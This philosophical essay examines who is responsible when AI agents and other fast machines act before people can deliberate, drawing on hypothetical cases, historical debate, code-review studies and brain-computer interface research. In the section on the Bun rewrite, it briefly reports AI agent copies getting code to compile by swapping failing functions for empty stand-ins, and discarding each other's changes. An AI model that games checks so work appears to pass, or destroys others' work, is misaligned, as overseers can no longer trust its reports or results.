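# Who is responsible when machines act faster than people can deliberate

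## What responsibility requires, and why speed threatens it

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm when that person helped to cause it, could have prevented it, and knew or should have known the risk. Philosophers have mostly worked out these requirements using simple examples in which a person acts and the result follows directly. The requirements are harder to apply to computers, which now trade shares, fend off network attacks and place orders before the people in charge can notice that anything has happened. Who is responsible for the results is a question for moral philosophy and law, and computer scientists have argued about it since at least 1960.

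Suppose the owner of a chain of hardware shops uses an AI agent to keep her shelves stocked. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions without a person approving each one. At two in the morning a supplier changes its catalogue, and the code that used to mean a box of screws now means a pallet. The agent keeps ordering, once every three seconds. After a hundred orders the spending passes a limit and the software emails the owner, who is asleep. By the time she reads the email at six, the agent has placed 4,800 wrong orders.

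### Five things "responsible" can mean

The owner, the agent, the supplier and the agent's developer all bear causal responsibility, since each played a part in the events that led to the pallets, but this settles little about who is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, gives the example of a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, killing her colleagues. We do not normally condemn her for their deaths, though we would if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

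Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The owner has a duty to monitor what her firm spends, and the developer to test what the agent does when a catalogue changes. These duties exist before anything goes wrong. The chapter argues that handing decisions to a machine makes the developer's duties heavier, because developers often cannot predict exactly what the machine will decide.

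Answerability means owing others an explanation, whether or not one is to blame. When the supplier asks about 4,800 pallets, the owner cannot reasonably say that the order has nothing to do with her. Blameworthiness means deserving blame, and she may well not deserve it if, for instance, she tested the agent carefully and the supplier gave no notice of the change. The handbook chapter does not sharply separate these two, since it calls a person morally responsible when she is a rightful candidate for praise or blame, even if she receives neither. Liability is the legal duty to bear the cost or a penalty, and a court may impose it without finding anyone blameworthy.

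Distinguishing these kinds of responsibility matters because speed leaves most of them unchanged. A machine's speed doesn't alter what caused an outcome, what duties the owner has, or whether she owes an explanation. Taddeo and Floridi (2018) describe models of "faultless" responsibility, built on ideas from the law of liability, which separate an agent's responsibility from its intentions and its ability to control the outcome. Such models can be applied to fast machines without difficulty. Speed does complicate blameworthiness, which depends on what the owner could do and what she could know.

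### Control and knowledge

The control condition requires that a responsible person had suitable control over what happened. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and risking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives a similar list, which puts control under causal connection, and adds that the person must have been free to choose. That last requirement raises little difficulty here, because nobody forced the owner to use a purchasing agent. The control and epistemic conditions raise more difficulty. Porter (2021) identifies them as the conditions that people fail to meet if there really are "responsibility gaps", harms for which someone ought to be responsible though nobody qualifies.

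The first requirement is control, which the owner lacked between two and six. The agent's speed was only part of the reason, and most of the damage happened because she was in bed. Had she been awake when the email arrived, she might have needed four minutes to read it, log in and find the off switch, and the agent would have placed 80 more orders in that time. If the agent placed ten orders a second, the email would go out after ten seconds, and the agent would place 2,400 more orders in the same four minutes. Being awake would help much less at that pace.

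The owner can lack the knowledge that responsibility requires, because she has no time to find out what the agent is doing while it runs, and an alert does not by itself tell her. The Stanford entry describes an operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine, who had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them and failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. The agent's owner could easily ignore an email that reads "spending limit exceeded" in the same way.

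A person's knowledge can also fall short before the machine starts, if they misjudge how fast it will act. The entry gives the example of a programmer who released an experimental worm on the early internet. He knew that the code would copy itself, but he was wrong about how fast, and the experiment got out of hand. Whether he was negligent is a fair question, given how little experience anyone had with worms at the time. What a person should have known grows with everyone's experience, so nobody would accept his excuse today, and presumably nobody would accept it from an owner who says she had no idea that software can repeat a mistake.

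According to the handbook chapter, the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow think responsibility requires control over a course of events after it has begun, which is more or less what fast machines take away. The chapter disagrees and gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car at that moment, but the chapter argues that she is still responsible because she knew about the risk, was able to weigh it, and chose to drive.

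It seems right that lack of control at the moment of harm is not enough to excuse someone. But the example depends heavily on what the driver knew, and the chapter accepts that there may be a gap where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Its test for users of AI is whether they could foresee the *kind* of accident, and speed makes that test harder to apply. The owner surely foresaw that the agent would occasionally order the wrong thing, and she accepted that risk. It is less clear that she thereby accepted the risk of 4,800 wrong orders in one night, though each is the kind of accident she foresaw.

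### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a lecture printed in *Science*, that human understanding must develop in step with a machine's performance to avoid disaster. He rejected the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but a machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it did so, and by then criticism comes too late to matter.

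Human slowness alone can remove control, even when a person fully understands the machine. In Wiener's example, a driver heading for a wall knows what a car is and what the brake does, but she may still hit the wall before she can react to what she sees. This is the point in the lecture that bears most directly on the control condition, because it doesn't depend on the machine being mysterious.

He then tied control to information with a comparison from neurology. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but they cannot stand up because they get no information about their body's position. An operator with a working off switch but no timely information about what the machine is doing is in much the same state, because she can stop it but does not know that she should.

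Wiener also described a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even in a slow factory if the owner learns of the problem too late. Wiener thought this difficulty arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He advised people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started to be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He had been saying something like this for years. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a rejected 1949 newspaper essay in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask.

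Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel worked at IBM and had written a checkers program that learned from play, so he knew at first hand the sort of machine Wiener was discussing. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

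The two men were largely answering different questions. Samuel was concerned with where a machine's aims come from, and Wiener with whether anyone can act in time. Both can be right about the purchasing agent, because every order followed from instructions that people had given, and nobody was in a position to stop it. Samuel's point helps with answerability, because it gives us reason to look for the people behind the machine. It does nothing to restore control, because a machine with no will of its own, such as a car, can still go out of control.

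Samuel's position also has a weakness on its own terms. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them. Samuel could fairly reply that a person had also written the rule by which the program learned. But then what people "put in" includes many results that nobody foresaw, and the epistemic condition is again hard to meet. This matters more with present systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data.

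Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because the computer had contributed a great deal to human progress. That is a judgment about how automation had turned out by then, and one can accept it and still think Wiener was right about the car and the wall.

### How far apart the timescales are

The size of the mismatch depends on which human activity one compares with which machine. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal and a couple of minutes to read a page. Careful deliberation, the conscious weighing of reasons for and against an action before taking it, may take an hour or several days. A committee may not meet for a week. An electronic exchange can complete a trade in under a thousandth of a second. A 2026 AI agent that runs on a language model is much slower, typically taking seconds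 or longer for each step, because it has to generate text and then wait for other software to respond.

The table compares these round figures for people with figures for two hypothetical machines, the purchasing agent at its original pace and a trading program that makes a thousand trades a second. Both machines run without pause.

| What the person does | Time | Orders by the purchasing agent | Trades by the program |
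|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to a warning light | ¼ second | 0 | 250 |
| Reads a one-page report | 2 minutes | 40 | 120,000 |
| Thinks a decision over | 1 hour | 1,200 | 3.6 million |
| Waits for a weekly committee | 1 week | 201,600 | about 605 million |

The zero in the first row is easy to overlook. The purchasing agent is slower than a human reflex, so a person with her hand on the switch could halt it between one order and the next if she only had to press when a light came on. She would not have time to read each order and consider whether it made sense. An agent like this leaves a person time to react but not to deliberate. The trading program is too fast for her to do either.

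Fast machines can also help people find things out sooner. Taddeo and Floridi report that AI security systems can cut the average time to identify and neutralise a cyberattack from 101 days to a few hours. A defender who learns of an attack within hours has far more control over what follows than one who learns of it more than three months later.

### Speed, autonomy and opacity

Fast AI systems tend to have two other properties that people confuse with speed, autonomy and opacity. Philosophers use "autonomy" for a person's capacity to act on her own reasons, but in computing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it usually refers to a system's ability to carry out complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings without a human in the loop. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees, and *Artificial Intelligence and New Paradigms of Human Decision Making* says that it may grow as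 the person delegating a task specifies less of it or gives up more of the checks on how it goes. A system is opaque when people cannot see, or cannot follow, how it arrives at its results.

If a thermostat checked the temperature a thousand times a second, its speed would raise no puzzle about who was responsible for the warmth of the room. The householder chose the temperature, and the rule the thermostat follows is so simple that she has nothing left to deliberate about and no reason to want a say in each click of the switch.

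People can also lack the understanding that responsibility requires when a system is slow. The Stanford entry discusses the risk scores that judges in several American states have used for sentencing and parole. In 2016, a civil society group analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants and found that they predicted reoffending poorly and seemed to be racially biased. Whether or not those findings were right, the investigation also showed that the judges did not fully understand how the scores were produced, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Having more time to decide on a sentence would not solve that problem.

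The Therac-25 is a grimmer example. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three of them. The accidents were spread over two years, which ought to have been long enough for someone to find the fault, but the entry lists inadequate follow-up of the accident reports among the causes, along with software errors and poor testing.

Changing one property at a time can show which one is causing the harm in a given case. If the purchasing agent placed a single order a day, the owner would probably notice the first pallet and call the supplier. If it kept its speed and attached a clear explanation to every order, she would still have 4,800 of them to read at six in the morning. So her problem is mostly speed. If the agent had instead been choosing slightly worse suppliers for months, for reasons nobody could reconstruct, slowing it down would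 help her very little.

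## Does machine speed shorten the delay between intention and consequence?

The agent places orders in seconds, but the goods still travel by lorry. When the owner of the hardware shops wakes at six to find 4,800 wrong orders, no pallet has moved. The supplier's warehouse opens at eight, so if she rings in time she can probably cancel most of them.

A fast machine shortens only the stages it carries out between a person's intention and its effect. In many tasks, people account for most of the remaining time, so anyone who wants results sooner has a reason to cut the human stages as well. These are often the stages in which someone could still change their mind and cancel the action.

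### The stages of the delay

Suppose the owner now wants a program that checks suppliers' catalogues for changed codes. Forming the intention may take her a minute, or a year if she keeps putting it off. She then instructs an AI agent, which writes and tests the program and passes the result to the people and software that need it. Someone reviews the result, and the effect follows. It may be physical, like a delivery, or institutional, like a contract that comes into force on the first of the month.

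The stages can overlap, and a reviewer may send the work back, but adding up their times as if they ran in sequence gives a fair idea of what speed can do. Suppose that, ignoring the other stages, the task used to take ten days, with eight spent on work a machine can do and two on human review. If a machine does its part a hundred times as fast, that part takes 0.08 days, or a little under two hours. The whole task then takes 2.08 days, which is only about 4.8 times as fast as before.

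In general, if people need *h* days and the machine's part used to take *m* days, then speeding up the machine's part by a factor of *s* gives

gain = (*h* + *m*) / (*h* + *m*/*s*)

The gain cannot exceed (*h* + *m*)/*h*, which is 5 in this example, however large *s* becomes. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law.

| Change to the ten-day task | Time it takes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Machine work 10 times as fast | 2.8 days | 3.6 |
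| Machine work 100 times as fast | 2.08 days | 4.8 |
| Machine work 1,000 times as fast | 2.008 days | 5.0 |
| 100 times as fast, review cut to one day | 1.08 days | 9.3 |
| 100 times as fast, no review | 0.08 days | 125 |

After the hundredfold speed-up, review takes up 96% of the remaining time. Making the machine ten times faster again would save less than two hours, while halving the review would save a whole day. A manager in a hurry therefore has more reason to shorten the review than to ask for a faster machine.

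Dropping the review altogether raises the gain to 125. It also cuts the time the owner has to change her mind from about two days to under two hours, during which she would not know what the agent had written.

The example assumes that review takes two days however the work gets done. Review might be shorter if another AI system helps the reviewer, or longer if the machine produces much more than a person would have.

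### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. He wanted to switch because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company had not yet released, so he is hardly a neutral source.

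Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three of the 1,448 files, and then ran as many as 64 copies of Claude at once. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. He merged the result into Bun's main code eleven days after starting, about 33 times as fast as he estimates the engineers would have done it.

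The change added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line per second, without sleeping, would take almost twelve days, longer than the translation took. Sumner relied instead on other copies of Claude, two for each piece of work, with instructions to find faults. These reviewers received the new code but not the reasoning behind it. He also had a test suite that made over a million checks, and he read a lot of the code himself, partly to see whether the AI reviewers were catching what they should.

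Sumner writes that when the code was merged, he was confident enough to commit to the new version but not to release it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began running on the new version on 17 June. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number that nobody had officially released. The Bun team released the first stable version in Rust on 20 August and announced it in *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026).

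The translation took 11 days, and the stable release came 98 days later, for a total of 109 days. If a translation by hand had taken a year and then another 98 days to reach a stable release, the whole project would have taken about 463 days. On that assumption, using Claude made the project about 4.2 times faster, which is close to the worked example. The comparison is rough, because engineers who spent a year on the code would have found some of the faults along the way, and the team spent part of the 98 days adding new features.

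Some of the wait was useful. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One came from a line of code that looked the same in both languages. Rust ran the line in the developers' test version but left it out of the finished product, so a feature that worked in testing sometimes broke for users.

It is not clear when Sumner first intended to replace Bun's code. He began with a week's experiment that he did not expect to work, and only decided to merge when much of the test suite started passing a few days in. He also writes that the team would never have spent a year translating the code by hand. AI made worthwhile a project that nobody would otherwise have seriously intended to do, so it is a little misleading to say that AI cut a year's delay to eleven days.

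Sumner promised on 9 May to explain the rewrite and published the explanation on 8 July. Willison (2026) remarked that the promise had been outstanding for much longer than the rewrite had taken. People who want an explanation from the person responsible for a change still have to wait for that person to write one.

### When people cannot review as fast as machines write

Sumner was one experienced engineer watching one project closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a whole company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally check before it is merged. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

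The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The main result was less human review per pull request.

| Share of pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

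The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of careful attention, and to have given the other pull requests little. A silent approval clearly takes less time, but whether it counts as a decision is a separate question.

These figures measure how much the company produced, not how long each change took. Output can rise without any single change being finished sooner. He and his colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 22% longer from the first saved change to the end of the process. The coding stage was about 3% shorter, but the wait for a first human reviewer was about 15% longer and the review itself about 20% longer.

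That suggests the time saved in writing code did not carry over into later stages, but it does not show that AI slowed the company down. The measurement starts when the developer first saves a change, so it misses earlier work, where AI may save the most time. Nobody recorded when a person first wanted the feature, which is when the delay between intention and consequence begins. The AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways the comparison missed.

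The company became faster again in 2026 by sending fewer changes through careful review, which was still slower than before the rush. This is the case described in the bottom row of the first table. In 2025 the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take about 66 hours or more, and this figure then fell. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the same figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rush.

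Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes after human review declined, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, so some of that review may not have been worth the time. But these measures would miss many security holes and any code that is becoming harder to maintain, and reviews in which someone commented declined most. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools, so other firms may gain less.

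*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same narrowing in a much larger group. It compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with similar developers from the same calendar week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools saved 180% more changes and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions for others to use). With agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose 741%, while releases rose 20%.

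Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines what comes out of the stage before it with fresh human effort. How far one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this means. If *A* is the machine's output and *H* is human effort, and both start at 1, then the final output is

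*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling *A* while holding *H* fixed raises final output by about 21%. Multiplying *A* by either ten or a million raises it by about 26%. The weights are illustrative, but any elasticity below 1 produces such a ceiling. Past a certain point, more code adds almost nothing to final output unless people can do more with it.

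Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. They cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or people need more time to find them. Either way, a developer who intends people to use her app must also wait for them to take it up, a human stage that no coding tool speeds up.

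AI has gone furthest in software, so other fields may differ. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that an AI tool cut the time for drafting applications to test new drugs by about 97%, with human experts still refining the drafts. That speed-up of about 33 times would reduce the ten-day example to 2.24 days, only slightly more than the 2.08 days left by a hundredfold speed-up. Most of the time is saved early, and nearly all the time that remains is the human part.

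Academic publishing may be heading the same way. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects that in the long run AI will both write and review papers, though this is an opinion piece with little evidence for the forecast. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the prose, since good prose no longer shows that anyone worked hard. Where possible, narrowing a review to what still needs human judgment is better than dropping the review, because it saves time and keeps a person involved.

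### More machine decisions for each human one

Speed can also increase the number of machine decisions that follow from one human decision, which is different from shortening the delay. Suppose a shop owner told her agent in March to keep the shelves stocked, and it places about 200 orders on a normal day. By October it has placed about 42,000 orders on a single instruction. Each order takes three seconds, but the latest carries out an intention she formed seven months earlier.

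If she replaced the agent with one ten times as fast, the three-second delay would fall to 0.3 seconds, but the intention would still be seven months old. It might well get older, because a buyer who chooses each order by hand reviews the reasons every time, while an owner whose agent handles everything has little occasion to reconsider her instruction. The machine can therefore shorten the delay between an empty shelf and an order while lengthening the delay between her intention and that order.

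She has two withdrawal windows of very different lengths. She could have revoked the instruction on any day since March, but she can stop a particular order only until the supplier acts on it. It would be odd to say either that she had no chance to prevent the October orders or that she had seven months to prevent the wrong ones, when nothing was wrong until the catalogue changed. This leaves open how far an instruction given in advance can make her responsible for each order.

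In the Bun project, the delay between intention and consequence was short, and machines made far more decisions than people did. Sumner started about 50 automated workflows, which produced 6,502 saved changes, or about 130 per workflow. At one stage, copies of Claude got the code to compile by replacing the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. Sumner added one rule to the AI reviewers' instructions, to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

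That one sentence exerted an impressive amount of control, but a bad one would have spread just as efficiently. About two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude were already disrupting each other's work with commands that set aside or threw away changes. Sumner could rewrite the instructions quickly because he was watching.

### Devices that act before the body does

The shortest delays are those between a person's decision to move and the movement itself. Some experimental brain-computer interfaces, which turn signals from the brain into commands for a machine, can detect that a person is about to move. This could save a fraction of a second that matters. But *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Mirabella, 2012) points out that the delay is useful because it gives people time to change course. The world can change between the decision and the movement, so people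 have developed the ability to cancel a movement that is already on its way, as when a pedestrian about to cross stops because a car has appeared.

Emergency braking is a good test of how much time a brain-computer interface could save. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 18 people drove a simulator at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind another car that sometimes braked hard. Electrodes recorded the drivers' brain activity and leg muscle activity, and software learned to tell the signals that come before emergency braking from those of ordinary driving. The researchers estimated that such a system would start braking about 130 milliseconds earlier, shortening the stopping distance by 3.66 metres. The signals also appeared in a second study with 20 people in a real car on a closed track.

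A driver's car can take about a second to slow appreciably after the brake light ahead comes on, so the device would remove about an eighth of the delay. The gain is modest compared with the software figures, but 3.66 metres could easily be enough to prevent an injury.

Whether the driver would lose anything depends on how late she can still change her mind. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, using a game between a person and a computer. According to Blankertz and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, ten people each had a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point for pressing the button while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light had turned red.

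In the first stage, the light turned red at random. The researchers used the brain signals from this stage to train software to predict when someone was about to move. The software relied mainly on the readiness potential, a slow build-up of brain activity that can begin more than a second before a movement. In the second and third stages, the software turned the light red when it predicted that the person was about to press.

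People won about two rounds in three against the random light, but only about one in three against the software. In roughly 20% of the rounds against the software, they pressed even though they had seen the light turn red. In another 15% they began to move but stopped before finishing the press. In the rest, the light turned red and the person didn't visibly move, which might mean they had cancelled early or the software had raised a false alarm. A second brain signal linked to preparing a movement appeared in these rounds but not in the random stage, so at least some were probably real cancellations.

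If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active, people could nearly always hold still. If it turned red later, they could not help starting to move, though they could sometimes still stop before pressing the button. Since the readiness potential begins more than a second before the movement, a person preparing to move has about 800 milliseconds in which she can cancel without moving at all.

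Suppose a device presses the button for her as soon as it detects the preparation, 500 milliseconds before she would have moved. It saves half a second, but for 300 milliseconds of that time she could still have decided against pressing it. She also loses the chance to stop halfway. For that reason, Blankertz and colleagues advise against triggering any critical action this way.

The 200 milliseconds is an estimate from only ten people, and the researchers expect the point to vary from one attempt to the next. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate of 130 milliseconds from a different method, in which people must hold back if a signal interrupts them when they are about to act. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* also describes a physical threshold. People can halt a movement that has partly started, as long as the change in the force they are applying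 has not gone too far.

The advice about critical actions seems to count against the braking device, and Blankertz and colleagues accept that a driver preparing to brake may realise that steering round the obstacle would be better. They also mention a milder use, tightening the seat belts when the brain signals appear. If the belts tighten and the driver then steers instead, it doesn't matter much. It makes sense for a device to take harmless actions early and wait longer before doing anything it cannot undo.

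The same equipment could also give people more time. For example, if a button starts a dangerous machine, software could detect that a person is trying to stop herself from pressing it, and block the machine even after she has pressed it.

### When does a passing thought count as an intention?

Someone walking over a bridge may suddenly imagine throwing her phone into the river, with no intention of doing it. A device that carried out the thought would impose on her an act she never chose. Acting on decoded intentions makes sense only if there is some way to tell an intention from a thought like this.

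A better test of intention than how long a thought lasts is whether she has settled the question, so that she would go ahead unless something new came up. A worry can last all day without becoming a plan, while a decision to brake takes a moment. The thought on the bridge clearly fails this test.

It is less clear that the signals in the duel pass. *Making sense of consciousness part 7 volition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the readiness potential may reflect an impulse to move, and that people decide whether to act on it later, around when they say they decided, 150 to 200 milliseconds before moving. The duel fits this reading fairly well, since people could still hold back until roughly that time. If the reading is right, a device that responds to the readiness potential acts on an impulse, before the person has decided whether to move.

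*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports that recent experiments seem to find the readiness potential before arbitrary choices, such as when to move a finger, but not before more deliberate ones. If that is right, a device triggered by this signal would respond to whims and miss the choices that people have thought about.

However, a settled intention may form well before the last second. The people in the duel had already decided to press the button and had left only the timing open. A driver likewise intends to avoid hitting the car in front long before she sees its brake light. An early brake carries out that intention even if she has not finished deciding what to do with her foot. The case of the phone on the bridge is different because the thought did not follow from an earlier decision.

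Asking the person afterwards whether she meant to act will not always settle the question either. According to the LessWrong post, if a delayed video or sound makes people think that their hand moved slightly later than it did, they also report having decided later. So their reports of the decision seem to depend partly on how they perceive the movement. If a device stimulated the driver's leg muscles with a small current, so that her own foot pressed the pedal a little before she would have pressed it, she might sincerely feel that she had braked by herself. That feeling would be some evidence that the device had done what she wanted, but it would not show that she could have stopped the device.

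### Who is responsible for what the device does?

Suppose a woman who cannot move or speak uses an interface that decodes her thoughts into messages. An insult about her sister crosses her mind, and the device sends it to the sister. The case against blaming her is that she did not decide to send the message and could not take it back by the time she knew about it, so she lacked the control that responsibility requires.

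Someone might answer that she had control earlier. Philosophers call it tracing when they ground responsibility for an outcome in an earlier choice that the person made with control and knowledge. If she knew that the device sometimes sent passing thoughts and switched it on anyway, she seems rather like the driver with epilepsy, who is responsible for the crash because she chose to drive.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, mainly because the woman may have to give up more than the driver. The driver could have taken a bus, but the woman may have no other way to communicate, and it seems harsh to blame her for accepting a small risk of rudeness so that she can talk. She is also less able to avoid the trouble once the device is on, because trying not to think of something often brings it to mind, while a driver can simply keep a foot off the pedal.

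Tracing works better when the user had real alternatives and the danger was serious. If a healthy person connected a weapon to a device that she knew could respond to a flash of anger, few people would accept that she hadn't meant to fire it. Tracing can therefore give different answers for two devices that work in the same way.

The sister still has people to ask. Only the woman can say with much authority that she did not mean to send the message. The developer has to explain why the device sent it. Someone chose how strong a signal the software needs before it acts. A lower threshold makes the device faster, but it also makes the device act on more thoughts that the user never meant to carry out. The person who set the threshold was deciding how much of the user's withdrawal window to give up, and had as much time to think about it as the project allowed.

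The device could easily show her each message for two seconds before sending it and let her cancel, a delay she would hardly notice. A braking device can't wait that long, because at 100 km/h the car would travel about 56 metres in those two seconds. Any say the driver has in what that device does must therefore come before she sets off.

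## Is deliberation necessary for responsibility?

A driver who brakes for a child in the road has no time to weigh the reasons for and against it, whether or not a device helps her. People still think of the braking as something she did. They are less sure about a machine's decisions, often because these come too quickly for anyone to have considered them. Set out in full, the worry is an argument:

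1. A person is responsible for an act only if she deliberated about it beforehand or could have done so.
2. When a machine acts faster than people can think, nobody deliberated about the act beforehand, and nobody could have.
3. So nobody is responsible for what the machine did.

"Responsible" has to mean blameworthy here, because a person can owe an explanation or compensation without having had time to think. Without the words "or could have done so", a man who left a loaded gun on the kitchen table could escape blame by pointing out that he hadn't thought about it.

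The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether each premise is true depends on when the person must have been able to deliberate. The owner of the hardware shops could not have considered the 3,000th wrong order in the three seconds before her agent placed it, but she had months to think about what the agent should do if a catalogue changed. If that kind of thinking counts as deliberation, the claim that nobody could have deliberated is false. So the argument works only if responsibility requires time to consider the particular act shortly before it happens, which people often lack even when they act without a machine.

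### Acting without deliberating

People can be responsible for things they do without deliberating. Someone who sneers at a friend's good news owes the friend an apology, even if the sneer took half a second. "I didn't think" is a weak excuse, because not thinking is part of what the friend minds. A nurse who checks every patient's wristband out of habit deserves credit for it, though she stopped deliberating about wristbands years ago. And if a driver swerves towards a crowded pavement to avoid a pothole, people will blame her at least a little, even if they make allowances for panic.

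Such acts are common. In *Introduction: Habitual Action, Automaticity, and Control*, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) quote William James's estimate that at least 99% of what people do is automatic and habitual, and add that habit would still be everywhere if he were wrong by half. The philosopher John Doris has argued against the view that human agency consists in judgment and behaviour ordered by conscious reflection. According to a review of his *Talking to Our Selves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he draws on a large body of evidence that people often act without reflecting and without knowing why.

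A defender of the argument could accept all this and say that people blame each other too much. Evidence about how people act cannot show that they deserve blame for it. But philosophers also object that deliberation cannot always come first.

Deliberating is something people do voluntarily and for reasons. A shopper who spends an hour comparing two drills has settled that the choice deserves an hour and that price matters more than colour. If she could do things for reasons only after deliberating, she would have to deliberate about how to compare the drills, and before that about how to deliberate about comparing them, and so on without end, so she could never begin. People must therefore be able to do some things for reasons without deliberating first.

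Requiring only that deliberation was possible does not obviously help. Suppose a quick act counts as the shopper's own because she could have deliberated about it. That possible deliberation can make the act her own only if she would have deliberated for reasons, which would require another possible deliberation.

This regress concerns acting for reasons, which is not the same as being responsible. Someone could accept the argument and still think that blame is unfair without time to reflect. But it removes the most natural motive for requiring deliberation, the belief that only deliberation can make an act a person's own.

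The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends a milder requirement. She holds that a person acts for a reason only if she recognises it as a reason and this recognition moves her. Her example is a man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His desire causes what he does, but it would be odd to call his behaviour rational.

Recognition can be quick, so a driver who brakes might pass this test. But the regress may return, because the man could also have been conditioned to recognise reasons. Korsgaard tries to stop it with principles that people follow simply by acting, such as taking the means to their ends. A critic can reply that if people can follow those principles without first recognising a reason to, they can presumably act on ordinary reasons the same way.

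Fast responses can also be intelligent. Some psychologists and philosophers trace moral intuitions to automatic emotional reactions, which makes the intuitions seem unintelligent. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, cites neuroscience research suggesting that the emotional system learns flexibly. If so, an experienced driver who slows down near a school before she could say why may be drawing on everything she has learned about children and roads.

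The fact that quick responses can track reasons does not explain every case of blame. A driver who learned on empty roads may have poor instincts through no fault of her own, and people may still blame her for hitting a cyclist whom most drivers would have avoided, even though her quick response failed to track the reasons. A better explanation may be that people answer for failures within the range of what they can reliably do, and a licensed driver can normally be relied on to avoid cyclists.

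### When a machine's act is not its principal's

The best reply is that a person's fast acts express that person's own attitudes, while a machine's fast acts need not express those of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The sneer took half a second, but the envy behind it was there before dinner. The driver's swerve showed what she was most anxious to protect. The owner, however, never wanted the 4,800 pallets of screws that the machine ordered.

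This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The revised argument no longer requires deliberation, because an act can also be a person's own by expressing her attitudes. That requirement is more believable, and the wrong orders seem to fail it.

Many acts that machines perform too fast for people to deliberate about would still express a person's attitudes. Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to turn down applicants with foreign-sounding names, and it rejects 300 people in a minute. He considered none of them individually, but every rejection expresses his prejudice, and slowing the agent down would not make the rejections any more attributable to him.

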